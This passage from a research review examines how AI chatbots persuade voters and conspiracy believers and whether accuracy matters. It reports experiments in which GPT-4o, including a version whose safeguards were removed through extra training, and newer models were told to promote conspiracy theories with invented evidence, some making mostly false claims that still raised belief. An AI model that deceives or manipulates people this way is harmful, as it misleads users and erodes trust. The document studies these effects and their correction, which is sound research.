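If voters could detect inaccurate claims, one might expect the right-leaning candidates' chatbots to persuade less. The table shows how much more likely participants were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the opponent's, in percentage points:

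| Country | Chatbot with fewer inaccurate claims | Chatbot with more inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| US | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

The less accurate side did a little worse in two countries and a little better in the third, and the uncertainty intervals overlap in each case. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only three pairs of candidates and they differed in much more than their chatbots' accuracy.

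Lin and colleagues instructed some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. Without facts, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. But for Carney and both Polish candidates, they found no significant difference in first-round vote choice between the versions with and without facts.

### Conspiracy theories

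The evidence that facts matter is more consistent for conspiracy theories. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers explain their theory to a chatbot, which then argued against it. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers looked for the cause by removing one feature at a time.

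With the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the variations made no detectable difference, including presenting the conversation as a debate and telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds. But when the chatbot was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This version removed reasoning and sources along with the facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

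A shorter version gives better evidence on that point. The chatbot used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. If each lost claim had reduced the effect by 0.30 points, as the political experiments would suggest, the shorter version should have done about 2.6 points worse than the standard one. After adjustment for initial belief, it did 2.7 points better, and the 95% interval extends to at most 1.5 points worse. The people, topics and scales differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the model may have dropped its weakest claims first, which would suggest that the choice of claims can matter more than their number.

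*Just the Facts* classifies the chatbot's claims by type but reports no accuracy scores. A related paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), found that when standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories with permission to lie, only 4.5% of its claims were false.

### Arguing for true and false conclusions

The same project provides the best comparison of accurate and inaccurate persuasion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for it or against it. A Perplexity model with web access scored the chatbot's claims from 0 to 100, and those below 40 counted as false. The researchers say the model's agreement with human fact-checkers is high, but they rely on earlier work for this. The same check classed 91% of the conspiracy theories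 as false.

Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o. One had lost its safeguards through extra training, one was the standard model, and one was the standard model with an instruction to use only accurate arguments:

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued | Shift towards its side (points) | Average accuracy score | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | for the theory | 13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
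| Safeguards removed | against it | 12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard | for the theory | 11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard | against it | 12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Accurate arguments only | for the theory | 4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Accurate arguments only | against it | 11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about equally persuasive on both sides, although it made far more false claims when it argued for the theory. Participants also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. The true side did better on one measure in the first experiment. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

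Instructing the chatbot to be accurate reduced its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly affected its success in refuting them. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did try, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. Conversations averaged between 12 and 13 relevant, checkable claims in all three experiments, so fewer claims probably don't explain the rest of the drop. Being free to make things up seems to have made the chatbot more persuasive. But the instruction may also have made its tone more cautious, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy.

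A fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When the models argued for a theory, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. All three still raised belief, by 23, 21 and 16 points respectively. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

Quiz experiments give a simpler test, because each question has a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adopted the assistant's answer in 79% of final trials, and in 82% of those where the assistant argued for a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised quiz accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers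 suggest that language models persuade partly by expressing more conviction than people do.

### Information or the appearance of evidence

A large number of claims can persuade in two ways. Suppose the owner of the lemon tree accepts B's diagnosis after reading its ten claims. She may have considered each claim and found that several fit her tree, or she may have considered none of them closely and assumed that anyone who knows ten things about lemon trees must be right about hers. In the second case, the number of claims is a cheap persuasive cue.

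Comparing true and false claims at equal density tests whether readers can tell them apart. It doesn't show which of these two processes is at work, because a reader who considers a false claim carefully and believes it is also responding to its content. To isolate the effect of volume, researchers could keep the number and accuracy of claims fixed and vary their relevance. One group would read ten true claims about the causes of yellow leaves, and another would read ten true ones about the history of lemon growing, before both read the same diagnosis. If the second group became almost as confident in the diagnosis as the first, volume would be acting as a cue. None of these experiments appears to have made that comparison.

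The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* come closest to varying the number of claims directly. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its claims fell by two thirds, from about 37 to 12 per conversation, but it lost less than a third of its persuasive effect (4.2 of roughly 14 points). The condition also changed length and speed, but across the experiments the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

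Participants in these conversations seem to have been poor judges of the accuracy of what they were told. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, so that feeling is poor evidence that someone has been informed. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, so this study, unlike the quiz experiments, found no sign that conviction explained the AI's advantage.

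The study offers three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or the number of claims may itself serve as a cue. The data fit all three, but a follow-up after a median of ten months gives slight evidence against the cue explanation. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so if people were responding to the number of claims, the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, who made fewer. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the human persuaders kept no larger a share of theirs.

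The claims alone don't determine how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. The chatbot made about two claims per message whether or not people received this warning, and 95% to 96% of the claims were accurate. Readers may have been sensible to discount even accurate claims, since an advocate can choose which ones to mention. A similar warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, though that experiment could have missed a moderate one.

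*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that how much people felt they had learned predicted changes in attitude (a correlation of 0.85) but not in behaviour (−0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for instance by signing a petition.

### Corrections after the persuasion

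Correcting the false claims can undo the persuasion, at least immediately. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants whom the chatbot had misled learned of the deception, and an AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below.

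The correction therefore more than reversed the effect, but the misleading conversation may still have had some lasting influence. Participants who heard only arguments against the theory ended up about 12 or 13 points below their starting belief, so those who were misled and then corrected remained more inclined to believe it. The correction may also have been less thorough, because it was meant to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory.

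These results don't show that a verdict beside each claim would work as well as the correction did. The correction combined an admission of deception with a persuasive conversation, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. Participants also received it immediately, as part of the study, whereas ordinary chatbot users would have to seek out a check or at least read one. A correction may not protect them next time, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

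Claim-level fact checks would catch even less when the persuasion relies on true statements. When standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories without the accuracy instruction, a perfect checker could have flagged about three false claims per conversation. With the instruction, it could have flagged fewer than one, but belief still rose by 4.6 points.
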